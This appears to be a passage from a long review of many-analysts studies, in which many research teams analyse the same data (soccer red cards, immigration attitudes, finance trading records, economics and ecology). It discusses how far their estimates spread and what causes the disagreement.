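The estimates at both ends of that range are among the least precise. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, have 95% confidence intervals of 1.03 to 11.47 and 0.11 to 78.66, and the lowest has an interval of 0.49 to 1.60. The middle half of the estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39, which gives a nonstandard error of 0.18, and 22 of the 29 lie between 1.10 and 1.48.

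Much of the disagreement between the teams' verdicts comes from how they calculated uncertainty. Team 6 and Team 30 both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but Team 6's interval was 0.77 to 2.13 and Team 30's was 1.04 to 1.57, so only Team 30's result was statistically significant. Teams 4 and 14 both estimated 1.21. Team 14's interval was 0.97 to 1.46, while Team 4's was 1.20 to 1.21 because Team 4 did not account for the same players and referees appearing repeatedly in the data.

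Converting the results to a common scale may have added some spread. Team 10 reported a standardised regression weight of 0.01, which the organisers treated as a correlation and converted by a standard formula to an odds ratio of 1.03. But the dataset contains only about one red card for every 80 player–referee pairs. With an outcome that rare, a rough calculation suggests that an odds ratio of 1.3 would produce a correlation of only about 0.01. Team 10 may therefore have agreed with the majority, even though its converted estimate ranks near the bottom.

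Silberzahn and colleagues looked for team characteristics that would explain the differences. Among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, and the median odds ratio was 1.39. Among the other teams, 68% found one, and the median was 1.30. The estimates varied equally in both groups. Analyses that other teams had rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for those rated lower, and their estimates varied no less.

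Prior beliefs also predicted the teams' estimates poorly. Before seeing the data, the team leaders rated how likely it was that referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly. Their answers had a correlation of 0.14 with the estimates they later reported. By the time they submitted their final analyses, the correlation between their beliefs and their estimates was 0.43, which looks more like leaders changing their minds because of their results than finding what they expected. With only 29 teams, however, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence of prior belief remains possible.

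The analysts' final views were closer than the 20–9 split suggests. In the last survey, 78% agreed that the data show a positive relationship whose cause is unknown. Analysts were much less inclined to attribute the relationship to biased referees.

The analysts never agreed on whether to adjust for a player's league and club. During the email discussion, the leader of Team 10 noticed that several null results came from teams that had made this adjustment. The file gives only the club and league at the time of data collection, but many of the red cards date from years earlier, when the player may have been elsewhere. The organisers asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their models without these variables, then let each team decide which version to keep. In a footnote to the published article, Daniel Molden, one of the analysts, argued that the adjustment was a major analytic mistake because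 150 to 200 players per league move every year, and that the organisers should not have accepted it as defensible.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

Silberzahn and colleagues considered their research question clear, and suspected that such a specific question had made the teams' results more alike. Auspurg and Brüderl disagreed in their 2021 reanalysis, concluding from the teams' reports that the teams had understood the question in at least four ways.

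Some teams took the research question literally, as asking whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards on average, which calls for a simple comparison with no covariates. Most took it as a question about discrimination, which means comparing players who differ in skin tone but are alike in everything that might legitimately lead to a red card, such as playing in defence. A third group looked for the model that best predicts red cards and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors. A few used the project to try unusual techniques and add variety to the set of analyses.

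Predicting red cards and estimating discrimination call for different covariates. Six teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored. Goals may help to predict red cards, but a player who is sent off has less time to score, so goals are partly a consequence of red cards. Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome can distort an estimate of discrimination.

Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort all 29 teams by aim, because most of the reports did not state one. They instead fixed the question as one about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis with 486 specifications. Age, height and weight could each be left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. Position could be left out or have 5 or 12 categories. Each model could adjust for club, league country or neither, and could include or omit the player's share of victories. The median odds ratio was 1.28, almost the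 same as the teams' median. The standard deviation was 0.06 across specifications, compared with 0.45 across teams.

The contrast is smaller without the two extreme estimates, because dropping them reduces the standard deviation across teams from 0.45 to about 0.18. The multiverse results were then about a third as spread out as those of the other 27 teams. The reanalysis also reduced sources of variation other than the ambiguity of the question. Every specification was a logistic regression on data that one pair of researchers had prepared, whereas the teams prepared their own data and used many kinds of model. Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that a multiverse does not capture coding errors or flaws in data preparation.

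The reanalysts made a more direct comparison using the ten teams they were certain had studied discrimination, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.10 and a median of 1.33. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement arose because teams read the question differently, but ten teams is a small sample, and the reanalysts could see each team's result when choosing which teams to include.

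A clear question did not reduce the split between significant and non-significant results. Of the 486 specifications, 68% gave a significant result, almost the same as the 69% of teams that found one. All the estimates were above 1, but the effect is close enough to the threshold of significance that small differences in specification determine whether the result is significant.

Estimates with a narrow spread can still all be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the result non-significant. They think it fairly likely that such factors would explain the effect away. One candidate is minutes played, since the file records only matches. All 486 models would share the resulting error, because none could adjust for a factor missing from the file.

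The organisers do not seem to have published a formal reply. Posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, show that one organiser, Brian Nosek, shared the reanalysis as a critique of how people had interpreted the study. In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, Auspurg and Brüderl still encourage the use of the design and recommend ways to improve it.

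### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran a larger project and recorded the teams' decisions in more detail. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the much-debated social science hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for government social policies.

The teams received International Social Survey Program data from 31 countries, covering up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. The survey asks people whether government should be responsible for things like pensions, health care and jobs. The organisers added two measures of immigration, the "stock", or immigrants as a share of the population, and the "flow", or net change in that stock. To get to know the data, each team first reproduced part of a published study. It then submitted a plan for its own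 analysis, which could use additional data, and carried it out. All researchers who finished became co-authors, whether or not their results were striking.

The teams submitted 1,261 models, of which 1,253 from 71 teams produced numerical estimates. One team submitted a single model and another submitted 124. No two models were identical. About 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the remaining 58% did not differ significantly from zero. Sixteen teams gave separate verdicts for stock and flow, which made 89 verdicts in total. In 54 of them the team rejected the hypothesis, in 23 it supported it, and in 12 it considered the hypothesis untestable with these data. (The article gives the 23 as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

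To explain the variation, Breznau and colleagues then coded 166 features of the models and teams, such as the survey question used, the countries included and the method of estimation, and kept the 107 that at least three teams shared. The coded features of research design explained 2.6% of the total variance in the numerical results. Expertise, attitudes to immigration and other characteristics of the researchers explained 1.2% at most. Breznau and colleagues used the phrase "hidden universe" of uncertainty for the 95.2% that remained unexplained.

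A team's decisions fully determine its result, because the same data and the same code produce the same estimate. The 2.6% describes how well a regression with 18 variables predicts the result from a coded list of decisions. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models by varying 23 decisions, and the same method explained only about 16% of the variance in that set, even though every decision was known. The other 84% presumably comes from decisions that matter only in combination, which this kind of regression mostly misses. The researchers did test many combinations in the teams' models without explaining more of the variance, but 71 teams are too few to test more than a handful at a time.

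Breznau and Rinke (2023) report in *Reply to Engzell* that only 11.2% of the total variance was between teams. The rest was among models that the same team submitted, for example one with stock and one with flow. When Breznau and colleagues looked only at differences between teams, the share of variance they could not explain fell to 82.4%.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) raised a more basic objection, that the estimates hardly differed. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, they found that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Each of these estimates implied that a one-unit increase in immigration goes with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 20% of a standard deviation is small. Because the dataset had tens of thousands of observations,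 even tiny effects could be statistically significant, so the teams could disagree about significance while nearly agreeing on size. Using a meta-analytic method that removes statistical error, Mathur and colleagues put 90% of the underlying effects in an even narrower range, from −0.014 to 0.014.

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, largely accepted this and wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They added that the teams had also relied on statistical significance. The share of a team's models that were significant explained 25% of the variation in verdicts, far more than any other variable. About a quarter of the verdicts supported the hypothesis although the effects were consistently tiny, and in an ordinary publication such a verdict would be the main reported finding.

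Mathur and colleagues are right about the estimates, but the narrower of their two ranges probably overstates the agreement between teams. Methods that remove statistical error usually assume that the errors are independent, but these estimates shared much of their error because they came from the same survey. Shared error does not make estimates differ, so subtracting each estimate's full error removes too much of the variation between them. The true range is therefore probably between ±0.014 and ±0.037.

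It is also hard to judge whether ±0.037 is small. Immigration varies between countries and years, while most differences in attitude are between people in the same country, so no national statistic could have a large effect on this scale. Mathur and colleagues themselves say that the importance of a standardised effect depends on context, and they invited the organisers to argue that the differences matter in substance. The organisers did not do so in their reply. On present evidence, nearly all the teams would agree on whether immigration has a large effect on support for social policy, but not on the direction of the effect.

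In a separate letter, the sociologist Per Engzell argued that more precise hypotheses and estimands would greatly reduce the variation. Breznau and Rinke agreed that precision matters, but replied that there was not yet evidence to show how much it would help.

The finding that researchers' attitudes made no difference is also in doubt. George Borjas and Breznau re-examined the same models in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024) and reported that teams who favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects on public support, while teams who opposed it tended to estimate more negative ones.

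### Brain scans, conversations, economics and ecology

Researchers in other fields have run similar projects, including a finance study with 164 teams. Four of these projects add to the evidence because their teams controlled different parts of the analysis.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team gave a yes or no verdict on each of nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a named region rises with the size of a possible gain. To reach a verdict, an analyst cleans the images and calculates a statistic for each of many thousands of tiny volumes of brain, which produces a map. The analyst then applies a threshold to decide which parts of the map count as active and checks whether any fall inside the region.

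No two teams used the same procedure. The share of teams that said yes was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. But many teams that gave opposite verdicts had similar maps before they applied a threshold, and when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found clear agreement on which regions were active.

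Schweinsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Same data, different conclusions*, let teams decide how to define the terms in the hypotheses. The teams used records of discussions among scientists to test how gender and professional status affect how much people say. One analyst could measure status by job title and another by citations or university rank. Schweinsberg and colleagues excluded analyses with statistical errors or code that did not run properly. Among the 29 that remained, some showed significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis. A multiverse analysis indicated that the choice of measures contributed to the spread in results beyond the contribution of statistical choices such as covariates.

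Silberzahn and colleagues described early results from this project in their own article and wrote that when analyses conflict so badly, the scientific community should have no faith in the hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong if the analysts measured different things. Highly cited scientists might talk more while scientists at famous universities talk less, and both results could be correct. The opposite signs would then mean that "status" is too vague for the hypothesis to be true or false as stated.

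In economics, much of researchers' freedom to make different choices lies in preparing the data. Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics*, had seven researchers independently reproduce each of two published findings. One was about the effect of compulsory schooling on teenage births, and the other was about whether health insurance tied to a job deters people from starting businesses. No two researchers ended up with the same sample size, and economists would not normally report many of the choices that caused these differences in an article. For one of the two findings, even the direction of the estimated effect varied.

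The standard deviation of the estimates was three to four times the average standard error. If all of that spread counts as between-team variance, the heterogeneity factor is between 3.2 and 4.1. These figures are rough because there were only seven estimates for each finding, but any one researcher's confidence interval would have been much too narrow as a guide to the others' estimates.

The largest of the four comes from biology. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to analyse two unpublished datasets, one on whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings in the nest, and the other on how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average blue tit effect was clearly negative, but individual estimates ranged from strongly negative to about zero, and a few were significantly positive. The average eucalyptus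 effect was near zero, and most estimates were small, with several extreme outliers. About a third of the eucalyptus estimates were significant in one direction or the other.

| Study | Teams | What the teams chose | Spread of estimates | Split of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | Covariates, exclusions, model | Odds ratios 0.89 to 2.93; middle half 1.21 to 1.39 | 20 significant, 9 not |
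| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Measures, countries and years, model, extra data | 90% within ±0.037 standard deviations | 23 support, 54 reject, 12 untestable |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 | Image processing, model, threshold | Verdicts only; many maps similar | On average 20% disagree with the majority |
| Schweinsberg and colleagues | 29 analyses | Meaning of the key concepts, covariates, model | Wide, with both signs | Some significant in opposite directions |
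| Huntington-Klein and colleagues | 7 for each of 2 findings | Data preparation, model | Standard deviation 3 to 4 times the average standard error | Significance varies for both, direction for one |
| Gould and colleagues | 174 over 2 datasets | Variables, exclusions, model | Blue tits: strongly negative to above zero. Eucalyptus: mostly near zero, with outliers | Blue tits: mostly negative. Eucalyptus: about a third significant, in both directions |

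The rows are not directly comparable, because the units differ and the organisers did different amounts of work before the teams began. They also cover few questions, all chosen by the organisers. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) sampled 100 published studies to avoid that problem.

### Which analyses were defensible

These projects measure variation among researchers who volunteered and finished. In Breznau and colleagues' study, 106 teams expressed interest, 88 completed the first questionnaire and 73 completed the study. Volunteers may differ from the people who would normally publish on a question, and they work under different conditions. Guaranteed co-authorship removes the temptation to search for a significant result, but it also means that a weak analysis has few consequences for its author. Auspurg and Brüderl found that many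 of the soccer teams said they would never have submitted their analysis to a journal. Some used methods they considered flawed, because they lacked time or computing power.

Peer review would probably have kept some of these analyses from being published, so the projects may overstate the disagreement in published research. They may also understate it, because in most of them the organisers supplied a dataset and a question, and researchers designing their own studies must choose both.

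Some of the spread comes from error. When Breznau and colleagues reran the teams' code, they could not reproduce some results because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the intended model. Those teams corrected their work, and some changed their conclusions. Few published analyses get this kind of check. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the variability in such projects to three avoidable pitfalls.

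The organisers usually answer such doubts with peer ratings. In the soccer study, two or three experts in the relevant technique assessed each analysis for seven possible statistical problems, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the odds ratios. But the two would be correlated only if poor analyses all erred in the same direction. If some flaws push an estimate up and others push it down, ratings should instead be compared with each analysis's distance from the typical result. Gould and colleagues did this and found no strong relationship. Their finding is better evidence, but it could mean either that sound analyses disagree as much as unsound ones or that reviewers are poor at telling them apart.

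Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 estimates from the soccer data form two clusters, with odds ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3, mainly because some models adjust for the player's club and others do not. If Molden is right that this adjustment is a mistake, the lower cluster should be dropped, which would narrow the spread further. Deciding this requires knowing how often players change clubs, whether some clubs teach a rougher style of play, and whether leading clubs avoid players who are often sent off. Neither the dataset nor the number of teams that adjusted for club provides this information.

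## What widens or narrows the spread between teams

The soccer and immigration projects leave the causes of disagreement uncertain, because their organisers could only compare teams that differed in dozens of ways at once. In two larger projects, the organisers asked the same teams for several answers and, between answers, changed what the teams had seen or what they were free to decide.

### Six questions about one market

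In *Non-Standard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023) gave 164 teams of one or two finance researchers the same 720 million trading records. The exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied the records, which cover trading from 2002 to 2018 in EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large euro-area companies. Just over half of the teams included an associate or full professor. 168 teams started, and only four dropped out.

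Each team estimated the average yearly percentage change in six features of the market. The organisers deliberately mixed abstract questions with concrete ones. There are many ways to measure market efficiency, for example, which is the extent to which prices follow a random walk. The clients' share of trading volume takes much less thought to measure, because each record shows whether the exchange member traded for a client or for itself.

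| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Nonstandard error | Range implied by standard errors | Nonstandard error after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1% | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Trading cost (realised bid–ask spread) | 0.0% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Clients' trading cost | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Share of client orders executed at the market price | 0.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
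| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0% | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 |

(All but the medians are in percentage points. The fourth column is 1.35 times the median standard error, which is the interquartile range that sampling error alone would produce if the teams had independent, normally distributed errors.)

The nonstandard error was twice the range that the standard errors imply for market efficiency, but smaller than that range for the two questions about shares. Shares change slowly, so their percentage trends are small whatever the method, but the comparison with standard errors suggests that the concrete questions did produce more agreement. Clients' trading revenue was an exception, because the organisers defined it fairly exactly and yet its estimates varied most. This is probably because revenue can be negative or close to zero, where percentage changes become enormous.

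Menkveld and colleagues chose the interquartile range because some estimates were implausibly large. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. That estimate raises the average across teams to +446% and the standard deviation to 5,818 percentage points, although half of the teams reported values between −6.2% and +0.5%.

Teams that use the same data don't necessarily share their sampling errors. Menkveld and colleagues reran the teams' main choices on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The sampling errors of different analysis paths had an average correlation of only 0.03 for market efficiency and 0.22 for the clients' share of volume. Some of the 6.7-point spread between teams is therefore ordinary sampling error. If the errors were fully independent and everything were normally distributed, removing them would leave a spread of 5.8 points and a heterogeneity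 factor of about 2.

In a working-paper version of the study, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2021) also counted results that were significant at the 5% level. For market efficiency, 23.8% of teams found a significant fall and 8.5% a significant rise. Even for the clients' share of volume, 45.7% found a significant fall and 3.7% a significant rise.

The teams did not expect so much disagreement. The organisers asked them to predict the standard deviation of the estimates for each question, and offered some of them $300 for coming within 50% of it. On average the predictions were 71.7% too low. Outliers account for much of this shortfall, and Menkveld and colleagues write that they should also have asked about the interquartile range. But even without the most extreme 5% of estimates, at least three quarters of the teams guessed too low for five of the six questions. The exception was the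 clients' share of volume, where the average prediction was only 9% too low.

### Four rounds of results

The teams submitted results four times in the first half of 2021. In the first round, they worked in secret, and each submitted a short paper and its code. Two of 34 outside researchers then reviewed each paper, and the teams could revise in response. Next, every team received the five highest-rated papers, anonymized, and could revise again. In the last round, teams reported final numbers without having to supply code, so they could adopt the result of a method they trusted but couldn't program.

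The nonstandard error, averaged over the six questions, started at 7.2 points. It fell to 6.2 after the reviewers' comments, 4.5 after the five papers and 3.8 in the last round, a total reduction of 47.2%. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell by 68.2%, and more than half of that drop followed the reviewers' comments. The total reductions are statistically significant, but most of the changes from one round to the next are not.

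The 47.2% comes from a regression that pools all six questions, but the change varied widely between them. The nonstandard error fell by 95% for clients' trading revenue and by 61% for market efficiency, but rose from 1.2 to 1.7 points for clients' share of volume. A simple average of the six values in the table falls by 71%, mostly because of trading revenue. Without that question, the average falls by just under half, close to the regression's 47.2%.

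### Which choices moved the estimates

Menkveld and colleagues used a multiverse analysis to trace the spread to particular decisions. They listed six to nine decisions for each question, with a few options for each, and asked every team which options came closest to what it had done. They then ran the combinations that teams had used. The resulting estimates varied about as much as the teams' own, but were poor predictors of any one team's estimate.

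The two decisions that mattered for nearly every question were how to model the trend and whether to work with daily, monthly or yearly figures. Suppose a measure with no trend alternates daily between 1 and 2. It rises by 100% one day and falls by 50% the next, so its average daily change is +25%. A researcher who multiplies that by 250 trading days will report growth of 6,250% a year. If the measure is one of inefficiency, reversing the sign turns this into a huge false decline in efficiency. Changes in logarithms avoid the problem because the rise and fall cancel out, and a straight line fitted to the data avoids it too.

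Sixty percent of the teams used percentage changes. When Menkveld and colleagues applied that method to market efficiency, the median estimate was −23,000% a year with daily figures, −200% with monthly figures and −4.56% with yearly ones.

For market efficiency, the results also depended on the time scale of the measure. Teams could test for a random walk by comparing price movements over seconds with those over minutes, or by comparing days with months. Nearly all the analyses at short time scales found a decline in efficiency, while about half of those at long time scales found an increase. Efficiency at short and long time scales are different estimands, so both findings could be true of the same market.

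For clients' trading revenue, the most influential decision was how to calculate a percentage change when revenue is negative. If clients lose 2 euros per trade one year and 3 the next, about 79% of the teams would call the change from −2 to −3 a 50% fall, and 21% would call it a 50% rise because the number is larger in absolute value. Menkveld and colleagues point out that each team may have considered the answer too obvious to need a decision.

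### One dataset of results, two conclusions

The 2021 working paper and the later version accepted by the *Journal of Finance* use the same teams and estimates, but their conclusions differ on whether better research produces less spread. In the working paper, disagreement varied only weakly with quality, but in the journal version it was clearly smaller among analyses that were easier to reproduce and among those that reviewers rated more highly.

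Both versions use three indicators of quality. The first is a score from Cascad, a French certification agency, for how well each team's code reproduced its reported numbers. The second is the reviewers' ratings, and the third combines the team's publications, seniority, experience and size. The table gives the change in spread associated with a one-standard-deviation improvement in each indicator, followed by the change over all rounds of feedback.

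| | 2021, all estimates | 2021, extremes pulled in | Journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of spread | Standard deviation | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
| Better reproducibility | Not significant | −12% | −25.0% |
| Higher reviewer rating | Not significant | Not significant | −33.3% |
| Higher team quality | Not significant | −8% (weak evidence) | +2.8% |
| All rounds of feedback | −8.5% | −53.5% | −47.2% |

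In the working paper, the organisers followed a plan they had registered before the project began. They calculated each estimate's distance from the average across teams, squared it, took the logarithm, and tested whether quality scores predicted the result. The outliers ruined this measure by pulling the average for market efficiency to +446%. A team that reported −1% was 447 points from that average, and a team that reported −20% was 466 points from it. Those distances are almost identical on a logarithmic scale, so the measure could not meaningfully distinguish the two teams, whatever their quality scores.

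Menkveld and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after winsorising the top and bottom 2.5% of values, which means replacing them with the cut-off values. The average for market efficiency then dropped to about −7.5%, and a relationship with reproducibility appeared. But the median was −1.1%, still about 6 percentage points from the average.

For the journal version, the researchers switched to quantile regression, which models the quartiles directly instead of distances from an average. If the lower quartile rises and the upper quartile falls as analyses score better, the middle half of the estimates narrows. An estimate of 74,491% has no more influence in this model than any other estimate above the upper quartile.

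The change followed comments from the journal's referees, which Menkveld and colleagues say probably reduced the nonstandard error of their own results. They also consider the two versions' results similar, because they calculate that a 10% improvement in reproducibility reduces the spread by 1.2% in one and 1.1% in the other. They seem to have made an error in converting units, since the reductions for an improvement of one standard deviation are 12% and 25%.

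The results of this study of analytic choice thus depended on its own choice of method. The later method suits the data much better, but the researchers adopted it after they had seen the results. The registered method gave a null result on quality mainly because it was very unlikely to give any other, so that result is poor evidence that quality makes no difference.

The finding on reproducibility is more convincing than the one on reviewers' ratings, because Cascad only checked whether the code produced the reported numbers. Reviewers saw the teams' results and may have marked papers down for odd-looking numbers, which would reduce the spread among highly rated papers even if the ratings did not track quality.

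Team quality has no clear relationship with spread in either version. In the journal version, the interquartile range was narrower for teams with a senior academic or a second member, but wider for teams with publications in top journals. The nine teams that scored high on every indicator still disagreed. Their estimates for market efficiency had a standard deviation of 10.1 points, compared with 20.6 for all teams after winsorising. Two of the nine found significant trends in opposite directions for clients' trading costs.

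### Taking choices away

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025), 146 teams answered the same question three times, with fewer choices left to them each time. They estimated how much a US programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, had changed the probability that the people it covered worked full-time. The programme, which began in 2012, lets some immigrants who came to the country illegally as children stay and work. The teams used data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for years between 2006 and 2016.

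In the first task, the organisers fixed little beyond the question and the source of the data. Each team downloaded its own extract, decided which people to compare, and chose a model. In the second task, the organisers specified exactly who belonged to the group affected by the programme and who to the comparison group. They told teams to measure how full-time work had changed in the affected group relative to the comparison group. The third task used the same design, but the organisers supplied a dataset with the people already selected, the two groups marked and the variables prepared.

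| Task | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of the estimated effect | Interquartile range of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and source of data | 3.1 points | 295,187 people |
| 2 | Also the two groups and the comparison | 4.0 points | 29,144 people |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points | Practically 0 |

Prescribing the design made the estimates slightly more spread out. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this to researchers who did not fully follow the instructions. The survey files had no column for membership of the affected group, so each team had to construct it from other variables. A team that followed the instructions exactly would have had the same sample as in the third task, where sample sizes barely differed. In the second task, sample sizes among the middle half of teams still differed by as many as 29,144 people, so many teams had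 built their groups differently.

The instructions may also have made such differences matter more. The second task covered a narrower range of ages than the first, and wrongly including or excluding a few thousand people changes the estimate more in a smaller sample. Because of the difference in ages, the two tasks also had slightly different estimands, so the ranges of their estimates are not perfectly comparable.

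The interquartile range fell to 2.4 points once every team had the same cleaned data. Huntington-Klein and colleagues conclude that data cleaning is a major source of disagreement. The evidence is only suggestive, because the reduction in variance was not statistically significant. As in the finance study, a few extreme estimates can dominate a variance, which makes a real change harder to detect. Some of the narrowing could also be due to practice, since all the teams did the tasks in the same order. A comparison group of teams that repeated the free analysis three times would have shown how much was due to practice.

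The third task also shows that data cleaning can explain only part of the spread. All teams analysed the same people, groups and outcome, but the interquartile range was still about three quarters of what it had been in the first task. The teams could then differ only in choices such as control variables, model form and estimation method.

### Weighing the causes

A vague question clearly widens the spread in some cases. The finance teams agreed more on the concrete questions, and several of the most influential decisions in that study were about what to estimate. The second economics task tested this more directly, partly in response to Auspurg and Brüderl's argument that the soccer teams had answered different questions. Making the question more precise did not narrow the spread of results, but the test is inconclusive because so many teams departed from the specification.

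Data preparation seems to matter much more in some fields than others. In the finance study, decisions such as whether to drop the first and last half hour of trading, or how to treat outliers, mostly had little effect compared with the choice of model. The trading records came from one exchange in a uniform format, whereas researchers using survey data have to build the variables that define who is in the study.

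It is harder to say how much of the spread comes from mistakes. Kummerfeld and Jones blame avoidable pitfalls for part of it. Menkveld and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that no analysis path is right in an absolute sense, and they use "error" to mean erratic behaviour.

Their own study supports both positions. Competent researchers can differ on whether to judge efficiency over minutes or months. But a decline of 23,000% a year is not a defensible reading of the data, because a quantity that cannot go below zero cannot fall by more than 100%. The failures to follow the design in the second economics task also look like mistakes, at least where the instructions were unambiguous.

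The link between reproducibility and spread also suggests that careless work adds to the disagreement between teams, because a team whose code does not produce its reported numbers has made a mistake somewhere. But reproducibility is only a partial check, since code that averages daily percentage changes and multiplies by 250 gives the same misleading answer on every run.

Neither project separates the spread caused by defensible choices from the spread caused by mistakes, although the two need different remedies. A checklist or an independent rerun of the code can remove mistakes. If two teams have sensibly chosen different estimands, checking their work won't change either estimate, and they can bring the estimates together only by agreeing on what to measure.

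### Whether convergence means accuracy

The finance teams agreed much more after feedback. But nobody knows the true trend in any of the six features, so nobody can check directly whether the estimates moved closer to it. Imitation would also have narrowed the spread. If every team had moved its estimate 47% of the way toward the average of the five circulated papers, the nonstandard error would have fallen by 47% whether or not that average was correct.

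Some of the convergence was almost certainly an improvement. The spread shrank most at the extremes, where many estimates were impossible for a real market. When reviewers' comments or a better paper lead a team to drop a trend of several thousand percent a year, its new estimate is very likely closer to the truth.

Teams also showed signs of imitating each other. The working paper tracks the spread of their t-values (each estimate divided by its standard error), which measure the strength of a team's statistical evidence. After winsorising, the standard deviation of the t-values rose by 14% when teams revised in response to reviewers and hardly changed when they revised after reading the five papers. It then fell by 30.5% in the last round, when teams no longer had to support their numbers with code. Menkveld and colleagues note that if teams give some weight to other people's results at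 that point, their own results must converge.

Feedback also shifted the teams' median estimates, which for trading cost moved from 0.0% to −2.3% a year. The teams may have learned that their first methods were poor, or they may have followed five papers that happened to report a decline. Those papers were selected by reviewers' ratings, so a method popular with 34 reviewers could have spread to 164 teams regardless of its merits.

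The finance study had no group that went without feedback, so the effect of feedback is difficult to isolate. Huntington-Klein and colleagues included such a group. After each task they randomly assigned two thirds of the researchers to review each other's work in pairs, and found that peer review had no effect on the reported results. Most researchers chose not to revise. Unlike in the finance study, the reviewers were fellow participants rather than senior outsiders, and nobody circulated model papers. The two findings are compatible if written comments do little by themselves and seeing other teams' work does more. The finance results fit that reading, since the nonstandard error fell by 1.0 point after the comments and by a further 1.7 after teams saw the five papers, though neither step is precisely estimated.

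Once teams have seen the same five papers, their results are no longer independent. The between-team variance is smaller in the final round than in the first, partly because of what the teams had read. The first-round spread is therefore the better guide to how far apart two teams would be if they had never been in contact.

Organisers could separate learning from imitation by giving teams artificial data with a built-in trend and sending the best papers to a random half of them. If those teams moved closer to one another but no closer to the trend than the other teams did, they would have copied rather than learned.

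## How large the spread is across many claims

The organisers of a many-analysts study choose its question, and they have a reason to prefer a topic with no agreed method, because disagreement between analysts makes a more striking demonstration. The soccer, immigration and finance projects could therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary published result depends on who analysed the data. Checking this requires a large set of claims that nobody chose for being contestable.

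### One hundred published claims

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* drew its claims from a stratified random sample of 600 articles. An earlier project called SCORE had selected these from about 30,000 articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The organisers worked through the sample until they had 100 articles whose data they could obtain and whose claim they could tie to a single statistical result. The fields included criminology, economics, psychology and sociology.

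Each claim was worded as a statement about the world, such as that earlier violent conflict makes a proliferation threat more salient, and the analysts chose which model to use. Of the 1,141 researchers who volunteered, 457 completed 504 reanalyses. They worked alone, chose claims close to their expertise, and usually received $100 per reanalysis.

Each analyst had two tasks. The first was to reach one conclusion about whether the data supported the claim, after running as many analyses as they liked. The second was to produce one statistic that the organisers could compare with a particular result in the original article. If the article contained several suitable results, the organisers narrowed the task, for example by specifying which cases to exclude, but they never prescribed the full model.

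### Two results of 34%

The project's two headline figures are both 34%, but they measure different things. In the first task, every analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors for 34 of the 100 claims. In the second, the organisers converted the results to Cohen's d where they could, which gave 396 comparisons with an original effect size, and 34% of those reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original.

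| | Share of individual reanalyses | Share of claims where every reanalysis qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within ±0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 | 5% of 95 |
| Effect size within ±0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 | 23% of 95 |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% of 504 | 34% of 100 |

Of the reanalyses, 26% did not reach the original conclusion. Nearly all of these found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% of all reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

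The share of claims with unanimous support depends on how many analysts the organisers recruit. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, five analysts would all agree on about 22% of claims, and ten would all agree on about 5%. The actual figure was higher, at 34%, because the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Counting claims where more than 80% of analysts agreed raises the figure only to 39%, but with five analysts this still requires unanimity, since four out of five is exactly 80%. For 80% of the claims, more than half of the analysts agreed with the original.

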